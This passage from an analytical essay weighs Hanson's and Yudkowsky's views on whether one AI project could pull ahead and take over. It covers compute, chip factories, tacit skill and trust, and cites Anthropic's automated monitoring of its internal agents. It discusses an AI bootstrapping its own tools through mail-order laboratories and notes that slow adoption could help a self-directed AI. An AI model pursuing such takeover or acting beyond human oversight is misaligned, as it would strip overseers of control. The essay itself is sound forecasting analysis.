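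Chips are harder to copy than ideas, but a shortage of chips has not kept followers far behind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. It scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and took about a hundred times as many operations. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its computers inefficiently, but comparisons of other pairs of models give similar results. One reason may be that followers already know which experiments worked, so they need to run far fewer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models and the rest into experiments.

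This advantage would shrink if the best algorithms worked only on a very large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of a company's algorithms and *T* its training computing power. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms bring nothing until the company has more chips. A rival with few chips could then steal the leader's algorithms without gaining from them, so ideas might leak freely while power did not. There is some evidence that recent algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, though nothing like as strongly as in this formula.

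### Factories, skill, experiments and trust

Even a project that left its rivals behind in software would still need chips and data centres. Chip factories take years to build, and data centres need land, electricity and permits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has considered the possibility that shortages of energy and chips will stall AI progress, but thinks this unlikely because it has seen no slowdown so far.

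Much practical skill is also missing from the written record, like the roasting of nardoo seeds that the explorers in Australia overlooked. AI is beginning to learn some of it from pictures. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. But noticing a backwards panel is easier than physically assembling the furniture, and a chip factory depends on many more adjustments that its technicians have never written down.

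Experiments take time no matter how fast the experimenter thinks, and even AI research uses most of its computing power on them. Building trust also takes time, because people usually want to see how a system behaves before they let it act unsupervised. Anthropic probably knows Claude better than anyone, yet it runs every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform through an automatic monitor and still has people review code. But of the roughly 100,000 transcripts its monitoring flags each week, only about 50 go to a human, so machines already do most of this supervision. Trust in an AI may therefore grow faster than trust in a new employee, whether or not that is justified.

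In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades, although most of the past three years came before the current systems. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because an AI that acted for itself wouldn't have to persuade managers to change how their firms work. Slow adoption might even help such an AI, since institutions would also be slow to use AI to defend themselves.

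Yudkowsky's answer to all these delays is that a mind that thought much faster than people would first build faster tools rather than keep waiting for human hands and machines. The AI in his protein scenario does this with the help of mail-order laboratories. Suppose the first new tool takes a year to make with existing equipment and each tool halves the time needed for the next. The whole series then takes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which is less than two years however many tools there are. If each tool cuts the time by nine-tenths, the limit is about 13 months.

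Yudkowsky is right that factories may not always be as slow as they are today. But the first step has to happen at the speed of the existing world, and it takes up most of the total time. If that step took a year, a rival six months behind would be halfway through its own first step when the leader finished, and governments would have had a year to notice. Yudkowsky's scenario is frightening because its first step takes only as long as a courier delivery, but nobody has shown that a first step can be that short.

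### Which observations would favour each side

The April 2026 jumps in hacking skill are a good test because they were large and clearly dated. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026, open-weight models will have caught up after the usual lag despite a sudden advance, as Hanson would expect. If none has matched it by mid-2027, the leading companies have probably found something that others can't easily copy.

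If Hanson is right, the lead among closed models will keep passing between companies even as AI does more of their research. Yudkowsky's view would gain strong support if one company kept the lead through several generations of models and its margin grew in months, not only in benchmark points. The same is true if one company's progress sped up while its staff and chips stayed the same, and its rivals' progress did not speed up too.

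Outsiders can't yet compare a company's best internal model with what its rivals have, which is the most important comparison. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, and they could do part of this by comparing unreleased models with released ones. If they found that the unreleased models were only a month or two ahead, public measurements would be a fair guide to how far apart the competitors are. A gap equal to several years of ordinary progress would mean that a local takeoff had begun without showing up in those measurements.

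If physical bottlenecks still made a new chip factory or drug take the usual number of years when AI planned the work, that would support the cultural objection. It would support Yudkowsky's view if a project built its own tools for the job and finished in a few weeks.
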